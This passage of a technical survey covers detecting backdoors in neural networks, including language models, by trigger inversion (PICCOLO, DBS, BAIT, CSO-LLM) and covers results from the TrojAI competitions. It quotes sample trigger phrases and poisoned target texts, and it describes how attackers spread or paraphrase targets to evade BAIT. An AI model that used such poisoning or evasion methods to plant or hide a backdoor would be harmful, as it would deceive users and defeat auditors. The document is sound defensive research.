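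Trying every combination of real tokens avoids this problem but takes too long. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so there are about 932 million possible two-token triggers and 28 trillion three-token triggers, counting different orders separately. A computer that tested a million candidates per second would need almost 11 months to try all the three-token triggers, and would have to repeat the search for every target label.

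Neural Cleanse can start with a large mask and shrink it gradually, but a phrase cannot be shrunk this way. A search that allows many words also finds natural triggers easily, since a few enthusiastic words can make a clean model classify a negative review as positive. Searches for text triggers therefore usually fix the number of tokens or words in advance, then compare how well the best candidates work for each label.

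### PICCOLO: a probability for every word

PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each of about 7,000 common words. It gives the model the average of these words' embeddings, weighted by the probabilities. Gradient descent can then raise the probability of words that push the prediction towards the target label.

PICCOLO works with whole words because a word may consist of several tokens. BERT, for example, splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues compared PICCOLO with GBDA, an attack on text classifiers that they adapted to search for triggers. GBDA adjusts each token separately, and it returned "im", "van" and "duty", which together worked on 70% of the sentences. PICCOLO found the right word, because raising the probability of "immensity" raises the probabilities of all three tokens at once.

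PICCOLO tests the highest-ranked words alone and in pairs, and reports a backdoor if any word or pair works on more than 90% of the sample sentences. This can miss a long trigger. One TrojAI model responded to "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", but no single word or pair from this phrase had a high success rate. Three of the words worked together, but the search had ranked one of them, "commentator", only 330th.

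A second test therefore checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any likely trigger word:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell whether the word is present in a sentence, using only the model's internal summary of that sentence. The classifier's weights show which entries of the summary record the word.
2. Measure how strongly each entry affects the score for the target label.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A total above 170 counts as a backdoor.

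In the model with the seven-word trigger, the total for "belief" was 193. In a clean model, the most likely word reached at most 119. PICCOLO can therefore detect a backdoor after recovering only part of its trigger.

In rounds 5 to 7 of TrojAI, PICCOLO classified between 85% and 98% of the models correctly, depending on the round and the model's design. When Liu and colleagues planted trigger words that were missing from PICCOLO's word list, it detected only 58% of the backdoors. Expanding the list to 21,000 words raised this to 85%.

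PICCOLO also detected Hidden Killer, an attack whose trigger is a sentence structure. For example, the attack rewrites "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to begin "when you see a child suffer". The rewritten training sentences contained phrases such as "when you" far more often than ordinary sentences did, so the models had learned to respond to the phrases themselves. DualTanh probably detected WaNet for a similar reason.

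### DBS: a mixture that narrows to one token

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, search over the whole token vocabulary instead of a list of common words. Their method, DBS, also replaces each unknown token with a weighted mix of embeddings. It gives every token j an adjustable score wⱼ and calculates its weight with the softmax function:

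αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(wₖ/τ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how evenly they spread. For example, if the only three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at a temperature of 5. At a temperature of 1, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at 0.2 the first token has more than 99% of the weight.

A high temperature makes the search easy but its results unreliable. Many mixtures that resemble no real token also produce the target label, because the model wasn't trained to handle them. At a low temperature, the mixture is close to a real token, but the loss has many steep peaks, and the search tends to get stuck on a token that works poorly.

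DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and lowers it in stages. The researchers reason that the real trigger has a very low loss at every temperature, so narrowing the search should not exclude it. If the loss is still high at a low temperature, the search must have settled on the wrong token, and DBS raises the temperature again to move away from it. This check is possible because a planted trigger works almost every time, so its loss should be close to zero. In most optimisation problems, the lowest achievable loss is unknown, so a bad solution can't be identified this way.

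DBS classifies a model as backdoored if the lowest loss it finds for any label is below a threshold. It consistently outperformed four competing methods on 1,584 models from TrojAI rounds 6 to 8 and 120 models with stealthier attacks.

### When the target is an unknown text

PICCOLO and DBS can search for a trigger for each possible label in turn. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, because an attacker can choose any text as the target. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token propaganda message. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible targets of that length, and each would need its own search.

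Even if a defender knew the target output, finding the trigger would be harder in a language model than in a classifier. The trigger has to make the model produce a whole series of tokens on many different prompts, and one wrong token can change the rest of the response.

Shen and colleagues tried finding the trigger and target together. They adjusted the trigger until the model gave similar next-token probabilities for different prompts, added the most likely token to the target, and repeated the process. The trigger had to satisfy another condition with each added token. In a test on one backdoored model, the loss fluctuated with all four optimisers they tried, including DBS. After 1,000 steps, it was around 4.5, while the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

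### BAIT: searching for the target instead

BAIT avoids searching for a trigger by exploiting how language models learn. A poisoned training example pairs a prompt containing the trigger with the target text. The model learns to predict each token of the target from everything before it, including the trigger and the target's earlier tokens. If ordinary responses rarely begin like the target, its first few tokens are enough to predict the rest, so a model given those tokens will tend to complete the target even when the prompt contains no trigger.

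Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Suppose the target has m tokens and the model has already received the first t − 1 of them after an arbitrary prompt. The average probability that it gives to token t is at least about

ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data and V is the vocabulary size. The model assigns an average probability of α to the whole target when the trigger is present, and of β to the correct response to an ordinary prompt.

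In one of their models, ε was 0.01, α was 0.8, β was 0.15 and m was 10, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The second term in the denominator is then only about one millionth, so the bound is approximately α^((t+1)/m), which is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the last. The poisoning rate cancels out because, even at 1%, poisoned examples are by far the most likely source of such an opening.

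The second term treats the model's ordinary alternatives as if they were spread evenly over the vocabulary. This is unrealistic for a target that starts with a common word, so the real probability can fall below the bound. BAIT allows for such cases in its search:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it after each of 20 clean prompts, as if the model had begun its response with it.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. If they are spread over many tokens, abandon this opening and try another.
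3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the text. If several are close, look one step further ahead for each of the top five, and add the one that leads to the most confident prediction.
4. Continue until the text ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of its tokens.
5. Repeat this for every possible first token. Report a backdoor if the highest average exceeds 0.9.

BAIT had to look ahead to recover one model's target, "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". But the most likely next word after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". BAIT therefore chose "have" and went on to recover the rest of the target.

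On 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that search for the trigger and target together averaged 0.61, not far above guessing. BAIT also separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones in a smaller test of 20 models with up to 70 billion parameters. It took an average of 13 minutes per model in the main test, but longer for models with larger vocabularies because it has to try every possible first token.

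BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so a defender can use it without access to the weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. Although OpenAI revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets exactly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, describe a similar effect they call "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its target text with unusually high and consistent confidence.

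An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the links between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through ordinary responses. This brought BAIT's score just below 0.9 only when the attacker modified 40% of the training data. At that rate, the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and it produced the target on about one in ten prompts without the trigger. Using 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target also lowered BAIT's score at a poisoning rate of 10%, but the attack worked only about half the time. At 20%, the attack worked on more than 90% of prompts, but BAIT detected it.

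A more serious limitation is that BAIT flags a model by finding a first token that leads to much the same continuation whatever the prompt (*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, 2026). A backdoor in a programming assistant may instead insert a security flaw into whatever code the user requests. Because that code changes with each request, BAIT may never find such a continuation.

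BAIT also doesn't return the trigger, so a defender learns what text the attacker wanted the model to write but not which prompts would produce it.

### Greedy search and natural trigger words

Newer work has returned to recovering the trigger itself, in language models that choose among a fixed set of answers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds the trigger from real tokens, one at a time. The method scores every token alone, keeps the best 20, tries adding every other token to each of these, and again keeps the best 20. For triggers of up to three tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522, a search of this kind needs about three million trials per label if it tries each new token in every position, compared with 28 trillion for an exhaustive search.

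A greedy search succeeds only if part of the trigger ranks highly by itself, and ordinary words can outrank it. For example, "magnificent" makes any competent model more likely to classify a review as positive, so it may score better than a single word from a planted phrase. Such words are like the antlers that made a clean image classifier predict "deer".

Li and colleagues first exclude the most obvious words with a blacklist. They ask the original model, before fine-tuning, how positive or negative each token is, and remove about 3,000 tokens for each label. They then score each remaining candidate z for target label t by

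L(z) = M(z) + λ·K(z)

M(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label after adding the candidate, so effective triggers have a low M(z). K(z) is the cosine similarity between the model's internal activations for the candidate and for clean examples of the target class. A word that naturally belongs with positive reviews has a high K(z), which worsens its score.

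The researchers tested the method on ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a small Google language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Five were clean, and the other five had a backdoor that made the model classify a negative review as positive if it contained the phrase "Tell me seriously". For three of the backdoored models, the attacker had added the phrase to between 0.5% and 1% of the negative training reviews and relabelled them as positive. For the other two, the attacker had added it to 5% or 7% of the positive training reviews without changing the labels, which is called clean-label poisoning.

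The token for "seriously" ranked among the top five in every backdoored model. In the two models for which Li and colleagues list three-token results, the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. The detection scores separated the five backdoors from all the other cases, but Li and colleagues drew the boundary after seeing the scores. The test was also very limited because it used ten copies of one small model.

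### CSO-LLM: penalising the direction of change

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test in June 2026. It drops the blacklist and adapts class subspace orthogonalization, the penalty on ordinary class features that Yang and colleagues had used for images. The new penalty, C(z), is high if a candidate shifts the model's activations from those of the original review towards those of typical reviews of the target class. A planted phrase should produce the target label without making the review resemble typical reviews of that class.

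In one backdoored copy of Flan-T5-small, "Effective" was the best single token by M(z), at 0.241. "Seriously" ranked only 830th, at 0.798. The penalty was 0.327 for "Effective" and 0.100 for "seriously". With a weight of 50, the combined scores were therefore

- "Effective": 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6
- "seriously": 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8

Lower values rank higher, so "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. A blacklist strict enough to remove the ordinary positive words could also have removed the trigger, because the model rated "seriously" by itself as at least 98% likely to be positive.

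The defender has to choose the penalty's weight and the layer in which to measure activations. CSO-LLM does this by fine-tuning copies of the suspect model, some on clean data and some with a known backdoor, and choosing the settings that best reveal that backdoor. The defender therefore doesn't need a separate model known to be clean.

Li and colleagues tested two sizes of Flan-T5 and two of Qwen3, a more recent model family from Alibaba. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or sorted questions into seven topics. The trigger was either "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb", and the attacker poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of the data. For each setting, the researchers trained ten backdoored models and ten clean ones.

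The table shows how many of the phrase's tokens each search recovered from the largest model on the question topics, out of a total of 30 (three in each of ten models). UAT is another attack on text classifiers that the researchers adapted for the comparison.

| Search | Clean-label poisoning, 10% | Changed labels, 2% |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Same search without the penalty | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
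| UAT | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| PICCOLO | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| DBS | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| GBDA | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

CSO-LLM and the same search without the penalty both found the token "mb" in all 20 models. The penalty therefore matters most for the phrase, whose individual words have weaker effects.

Exact recovery is a harsh measure for PICCOLO, which only tries to find some likely trigger words. PICCOLO did better at detection on film reviews, where it detected 40% to 90% of the backdoors in Flan-T5-small with no false alarms. On the question topics with the largest model, it detected only one of 40. CSO-LLM detected 38 of those 40 and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean models, while DBS detected 15 and wrongly flagged nine.

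CSO-LLM's main drawback is its running time. On Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, the token search took 1,400 minutes, even though there were only two labels. A second version, which searches over embeddings instead, took 20 minutes and had only slightly lower detection rates. The vectors it finds need not match real tokens, so it can't reveal the trigger, but they can still help to detect a backdoor if the penalty prevents the search from using ordinary class features.

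Both versions missed all ten backdoors triggered by "fabulous magnificent", a phrase that shares the target class's ordinary features. However, the attack was less stealthy because other positive words, such as "excellent", also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. A filter that removes out-of-context words caught both trigger words.

### How far the tests reach

In their January 2026 report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. BAIT, which came first in a language-model round, helps to reconcile the two statements because it succeeded by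 abandoning the traditional search for a trigger.

BAIT's computing time is practical for models with up to 70 billion parameters if the backdoor produces a nearly fixed text. CSO-LLM is also fast enough for models with up to 4 billion parameters when the trigger is a fixed phrase of up to three tokens and the model chooses among a few known answers. Its developers describe handling unrestricted responses as a much more ambitious goal for future work.

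Reese and colleagues also warn about triggers based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. CSO-LLM's tests include no such triggers. It might be impossible to reproduce one with a short phrase, so a search for the fewest tokens could fail even with unlimited computing time. BAIT does not depend on the trigger's form, but its tests mostly used fixed words and sentences as triggers.

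*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), from Microsoft, extracts candidate triggers from text that a text-generating model has memorised. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce some of them. It then looks for the unusual output probabilities and internal attention patterns that appear when a prompt contains a trigger. The method needs no gradients and no prior knowledge of the trigger or target, but it depends on the model having memorised enough of the poisoned text to reproduce it.

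## How trigger inversion performed in independent tests

In most comparisons so far, researchers tested their own methods, and the results for a single method, such as Neural Cleanse, varied widely from one comparison to another. TrojAI, the US government's research programme on backdoors, asked several teams to judge which networks in the same withheld set had backdoors.

### The TrojAI competitions

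The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency for the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI in February 2019. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran its tests. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators built 19,264 networks for the competitions, about half of them with a backdoor. The largest were language models with 9 billion parameters.

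Each round had its own task, such as classifying traffic signs or answering questions about a text. The evaluators published some networks so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the test networks hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran without internet access. Each detector had to give the probability that each network contained a backdoor.

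Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every 12 hours and see its score, so they could fit it to the hidden networks by trial and error. To check for this overfitting, the evaluators kept a third set of networks in most rounds.

The independent tests used two metrics, AUC and cross-entropy. AUC measures how reliably a detector ranks backdoored networks above clean ones. Cross-entropy is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69.

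Suppose a detector gives three backdoored networks probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored network scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, so the detector's AUC is 0.89, and its cross-entropy is 0.38. Dividing all six probabilities by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but raise the cross-entropy to 1.37.

TrojAI first ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0 and 1. The evaluators later made AUC the main score because they cared more about whether a detector could distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones.

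An AUC does not give a false-alarm rate, but if the scores of clean and backdoored networks were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 could catch 84% of the backdoored networks while flagging 16% of the clean ones. The false-alarm rate could be higher outside the competition, because the evaluators tried to make the competition's networks resistant to adversarial examples, which detectors can mistake for backdoors.

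### Results by round

The table gives the AUC for each team's inversion methods, with cross-entropy in brackets. The Purdue team included researchers from the University of Massachusetts, and the research institute SRI worked with several universities.

| Round | Hidden test networks | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.71 (6.19) | 0.88 (0.47) |
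| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.65 (1.54) | 0.91 (0.37) |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.61 (1.35) | 0.93 (0.34) |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | – |
| Sentiment of text, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | – |
| Finding names in text, May 2021 | 384 | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | – |
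| Three earlier text tasks combined, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 (0.17) | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | – | – | 0.86 (0.48) |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 (0.28) | – | – |

Reese and colleagues list inversion results for 17 of the 25 detection rounds and say the methods achieved acceptable scores in those rounds. The list therefore probably leaves out the rounds in which inversion did badly.

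The five rounds not shown here include several near-perfect scores, most of them achieved without searching for a trigger. SRI had an AUC of 1.00 in two rounds on agents that navigate a simple simulated world. Its detector measured how strongly an agent's decisions responded to small changes in its observations, without reconstructing a trigger. SRI also scored 0.99 on Android malware classifiers and 0.71 on classifiers of botnet traffic.

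Purdue and SRI both scored 1.00 in the first round on large language models, in April 2024. Purdue used BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target text, and SRI looked for text that the model had memorised. The round had only 12 hidden models, and the evaluators found that the models' fixed trigger phrases made detection very easy. For example, given the word "mercury", one model completed its trigger phrase with "laboratory thermometer". In a later round, the trigger made a model answer correctly and then move on to an advertisement, whose wording could vary each time. Reese and colleagues list no inversion score for that round.

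### Differences between teams

In the three image rounds that both teams entered, Purdue's AUC was 0.90 to 0.92 and Indiana's was 0.61 to 0.71, a difference too large to be chance. Indiana's cross-entropy was also above 0.69, the score for always answering 50%, so its detector often assigned high probabilities to wrong answers.

Indiana narrowly beat Purdue in the first text round but fell well behind in the next, which had the same task, so doing well in one round did not guarantee doing well in another.

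The results do not show how much of the gap came from tuning, because the teams also used different methods. But at least one of Purdue's scanners, K-Arm, relied on a trigger-size limit chosen for the TrojAI networks. A user with an unfamiliar network would have to choose such settings without labelled examples.

SRI used labelled networks more directly. Its TopoTrigger method searches for a patch trigger several times, using a diversity penalty to push each search towards a different result and a second penalty to discourage masks in separate pieces. It then measures the shape, colour and success rate of the recovered triggers, and a small neural network uses these measurements to classify the suspect network as backdoored or clean. Every tenfold increase in the number of labelled training networks raised the detector's accuracy by about 10%.

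The evaluators later published fewer networks, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored example, to encourage methods that needed less fitting. Purdue developed BAIT for the first version of the April 2024 language-model round, and it scored 1.00 on a revised version at the first attempt, without further tuning.

### Finding triggers in object detectors

An object detector outputs many boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, so a scanner has to consider which object the trigger affects, which label it produces and which box it changes. Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar scanners averaged 50 hours per network when adapted to this task, while the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes.

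Purdue's ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds. It first uses a few clean images to select the most likely pairs of source class and target label. For each pair, it briefly optimises a trigger to change all the boxes at once, then continues with only the boxes that have unusually high confidence in the target label. Across 594 networks from the two object-detection rounds, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for six adapted image scanners.

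It was still difficult to tell whether a network had a backdoor. Attackers can train a network to respond only to a trigger's exact pattern, so a search that comes close to that pattern may recover a trigger that works on only 50% to 70% of images. Some patches work on more than half of images even in clean networks. ODSCAN therefore also measures how confidently the network assigns the target label to the affected boxes.

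### Comparison with weight analysis

The main alternative to trigger inversion in TrojAI was weight analysis, which looks for signs of a backdoor in a network's weights without running the network. A typical version trains a classifier on statistics of each layer's weights, such as their average and spread, using networks already known to be clean or backdoored. DFBScanner, the final-layer detector described earlier, is a recent, related method.

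Weight analysis is usually much faster. In six of the seven rounds reported, one team's detector scanned all of a round's networks in 9 to 50 minutes. The February 2023 object-detection round took 34 hours because the detector calculated a large number of features.

Neither inversion nor weight analysis was always more accurate. On the August 2022 object detectors, a customised version of ODSCAN had the best inversion result, an AUC of 0.96, and a linear classifier that used the weights directly matched it. On the September 2022 image classifiers, the linear classifier scored 0.99, while SRI's inversion method scored 0.86. But on the February 2023 object detectors, inversion scored 0.93, while the detector based on layer statistics scored 0.75 and the linear classifier scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

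The August 2022 round used one dataset and two network designs, whereas the February 2023 round used several datasets and a wider range of designs. A classifier trained on other networks' weights works best when the suspect network resembles those networks. Trigger inversion can search for a trigger without this resemblance, although its thresholds may depend on it.

Weight analysis also works better when the networks started from the same pretrained model, because each one can be compared with the original. Networks trained from scratch can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the same position in two networks may have different roles. Sorting the weights by size removes this difference. In a separate competition, sorting raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. But for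 fine-tuned networks in TrojAI, sorting discarded useful information, and the AUC for one design fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

Weight analysis is harder on larger networks because a backdoor can be the combined effect of many changes, each too small to stand out. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection accuracy fell as the networks grew. Reese and colleagues caution that larger networks also have more features for the classifier to consider, so it needs more examples to avoid overfitting.

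Inversion also gives the defender a trigger to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weight analysis to select suspicious networks and trigger inversion to check them.

### Stated limits of trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues warn that inversion can struggle with complex triggers, several triggers that share a target label, and triggers that an attacker has made to look like an ordinary part of the data. They also consider it too demanding for some large-scale or real-time uses.

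A method that works on images needs substantial changes before it can scan language models or other kinds of network. The teams did well in several domains, but they had to do new development work for each one, so their results do not show that one scanner could handle them all.

### The TrojanZoo benchmark

TrojAI kept its test networks secret, so outsiders could not easily see which attacks a detector missed. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an open platform where anyone could run a chosen defence against a chosen attack. The platform is now mainly of historical interest because it predates most methods for warps, filters and input-dependent triggers.

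The researchers used the anomaly index to compare five detectors on eight attacks. The average index for the target label was above the usual threshold of 2 in six attacks with Neural Cleanse and TABOR, and in all seven tested with ABS. With the other two detectors, it never reached 2. Some averages were close to the threshold, such as 2.12 with Neural Cleanse and 2.01 with TABOR for an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. The published index values cover only backdoored networks, so they don't show how often each detector would raise a false alarm.

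ABS was the best detector, but it often recovered the trigger less accurately than other methods did. The planted trigger was a 3 × 3 square. For the BadNets attack, the recovered mask had an l1 norm of 4.98 with Neural Cleanse, 5.63 with TABOR and 17.74 with ABS. Pang and colleagues measured the overlap between the recovered and planted masks as the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.70 for TABOR, 0.55 for Neural Cleanse and 0.42 for ABS. They suggest that ABS recovers less of the trigger because it concentrates on the most abnormal neuron, while the backdoor may involve several. A defender might therefore want to use one method to detect a backdoor and another to recover its trigger.

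The best recovery method also depended on the attack. On Trojan Attack, for example, Neural Cleanse had an overlap of 0.70 and TABOR only 0.42. In an earlier version of the paper, Pang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who plants one trigger in effect plants a whole range of related ones. They also found that six of the seven attacks they tried had success rates of at least 90% with a single-pixel trigger. The planted trigger that an l0 search has to find could therefore be a single pixel.

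Attackers can train backdoors to resist trigger inversion, so tests against fixed attacks may overstate how well a detector would do against someone who knows how it works.

### How many predictions a search needs

Some defenders have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and observe the predictions, perhaps through a paid online service, but can't see the network's weights. Each prediction counts as one query. In October 2026, *What Response Marginals Miss* examined how many queries such a defender needs to find a working trigger if computation is unlimited.

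The defender knows the target label and has a list of candidate triggers. They also have a list of possible networks and know how each would respond to every candidate, but they don't know which network they are facing. They can choose each query based on the earlier answers. They aim to name any candidate whose attack success rate reaches a set threshold, whether or not it is the planted trigger.

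A simple approach is to test candidates at random. Suppose 1% of them work, every candidate's success rate is at least ten percentage points above or below the threshold, and the defender accepts a 5% risk of failure. The paper's formula then gives 369 candidates, each tested on 515 images, for a total of about 190,000 queries. This is enough, but a defender who used each answer to choose the next query might need far fewer.

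Hwang and Seok show that how much this helps depends on details that success rates do not capture. They construct two families of H possible networks, called FAST and SLOW, with H candidate triggers. In each family, exactly one candidate works on each network, and it is different for every network. Every candidate has the same success rate on corresponding networks in the two families. Across all the networks, each query also produces every label equally often in both families.

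The families differ only in which networks give which wrong labels. When there are 24 possible networks, 16 form a core group. In FAST, each useful query splits the remaining core networks in half, so four queries narrow the 16 to one. In SLOW, the same queries also divide the 16 evenly between two labels, but within a certain set of eight, each query separates only one network from the rest, so the defender may need seven queries.

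Their main theorem gives the smallest number of queries that guarantees success:

- **FAST:** log₂(2H/3)
- **SLOW:** H/3 − 1, for families of at least 12 networks
- **Either family, if the defender learns only whether the target label appeared:** H − 1

In the last case, each failed query rules out just one candidate, and the defender can identify the final one without testing it. With about 1.6 million possible networks (H = 3 × 2¹⁹), the three numbers are 20, 524,287 and 1,572,863. Unlimited computation doesn't reduce these numbers, because they measure how much information the answers provide.

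For any fixed risk of failure below 100%, the number of queries still grows with the logarithm of H for FAST and in proportion to H for SLOW. A second construction, in which two triggers work on each network, has a similar gap.

Hwang and Seok also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 to behave like the two families, with candidate triggers that overwrite a 4 × 4 corner of each image. All 6,048 responses matched the design, and each intended trigger worked on at least 99.97% of test images.

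| Possible networks | FAST | SLOW | Target label or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

A black-box scanner should therefore take into account which wrong label the network predicts, not just whether the trigger worked. If a service reveals only whether the trigger worked, as with a face-recognition lock that opens for one person, a scanner may have to try almost every candidate. The number of candidates and their success rates are also not enough to predict how many queries a scan will need.

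The theorem doesn't give a number for ordinary networks, because the researchers chose the responses in both families to create the gap. In practice, similar triggers often have similar effects, which can guide a search, but a defender will rarely have a complete list of possible networks and their responses. The limits also apply only to defenders who see nothing but labels. Some black-box scanners use the network's probabilities, and a defender with the weights can calculate gradients. Both provide more information per query than labels do.

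## Unlearning the backdoor with the recovered trigger

A defender who finds a backdoor can discard the network, but may have nothing to replace it with. Wang and colleagues mention users with an uncommon task that no other supplier covers, and users who never received the training data. These users have to repair their existing network. They can use the recovered trigger to produce examples of the behaviour they need to correct.

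### Retraining with the true labels

Neural Cleanse's repair resembles the original attack, except that the labels stay correct:

1. Take a sample of clean images one tenth the size of the training set.
2. Stamp the recovered trigger on 20% of the sample.
3. Keep the true labels, so that a 7 with the trigger is still labelled 7.
4. Train the network on the whole sample for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data.

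Each stamped image contradicts the link the model learned between the trigger and the target label, so training on these images weakens that link. The unstamped images help preserve clean accuracy. Researchers call this kind of repair unlearning.

Wang and colleagues retrained their six backdoored networks with the recovered trigger, using the full training set for PubFig because it was small. They then measured how often the planted trigger still worked. For comparison, they repeated the retraining with the planted trigger instead, and then with no trigger.

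| Network | Attack success before | After, recovered trigger | After, planted trigger | After, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

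Retraining with the recovered trigger worked nearly as well as retraining with the planted one. On the four BadNets networks, retraining on clean images alone left the attack success rate above 93%. Clean images never activate the backdoor, so training on them does little to change it.

In the two Trojan Attack networks, by contrast, training on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest that Trojan Attack depends on a few precisely adjusted neurons, which ordinary training can reset, while BadNets changes every layer. These two networks are therefore weak evidence that the recovered trigger helps. In Trojan Square, it accounts for at most the difference between 10.91% and 3.70%.

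Clean accuracy fell most on the traffic sign dataset (GTSRB), from 96.51% to 92.91%. The stamped images probably did not cause this drop, since retraining on clean images alone lowered accuracy even more, to 92.02%. In Trojan Square, clean accuracy rose from 70.80% to 79.20%, slightly above the 77.2% the network had before the attack.

The method also reduced attack success to below 4.2% when every pixel of the planted square had a random colour. In a GTSRB network with a separate backdoor on each of its 43 labels, the anomaly index did not help, but retraining against all 43 recovered triggers cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. Wang and colleagues report that the method takes one to two orders of magnitude less computation than training a network from scratch.

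### Filtering inputs and pruning neurons

A defender can also use the recovered trigger without retraining. Wang and colleagues built a filter that checks each input while the network is in use. It averages the activations of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the recovered trigger, and rejects the input if the average is above a threshold.

When the threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of images with the planted trigger on each BadNets network. On the two Trojan Attack networks, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%. Rejecting one clean image in 20 would be unacceptable for most applications, but a filter can protect users while the defender repairs the network.

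Pruning permanently sets the output of selected neurons to zero. The defender ranks neurons by how much more strongly they respond to images with the recovered trigger than to clean ones, then prunes them in that order until the recovered trigger stops working. In the traffic-sign network, this required pruning about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% had been enough to produce the attack, but many lower-ranked neurons could still produce it after those were removed.

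The results of pruning also depend on the layer. YouTube Face has only 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer, and many of them contribute to both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning there reduced attack success to 1.6% but also lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. When the researchers pruned the last convolutional layer, attack success fell below 1% on all four BadNets networks, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%.

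Pruning failed to remove the backdoor from the Trojan Square network. After Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger, that trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3%. They attribute the gap to how poorly the two triggers' neuron activations match.

A real defender would have seen only the 10.1%, because they wouldn't know the planted trigger. Testing a repair with the same recovered trigger used to make it can therefore give false reassurance. Searching the repaired network for triggers again, preferably with a different norm or method, is a better test, but it can miss the planted trigger for the same reasons as the original search.

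### Several triggers for one label

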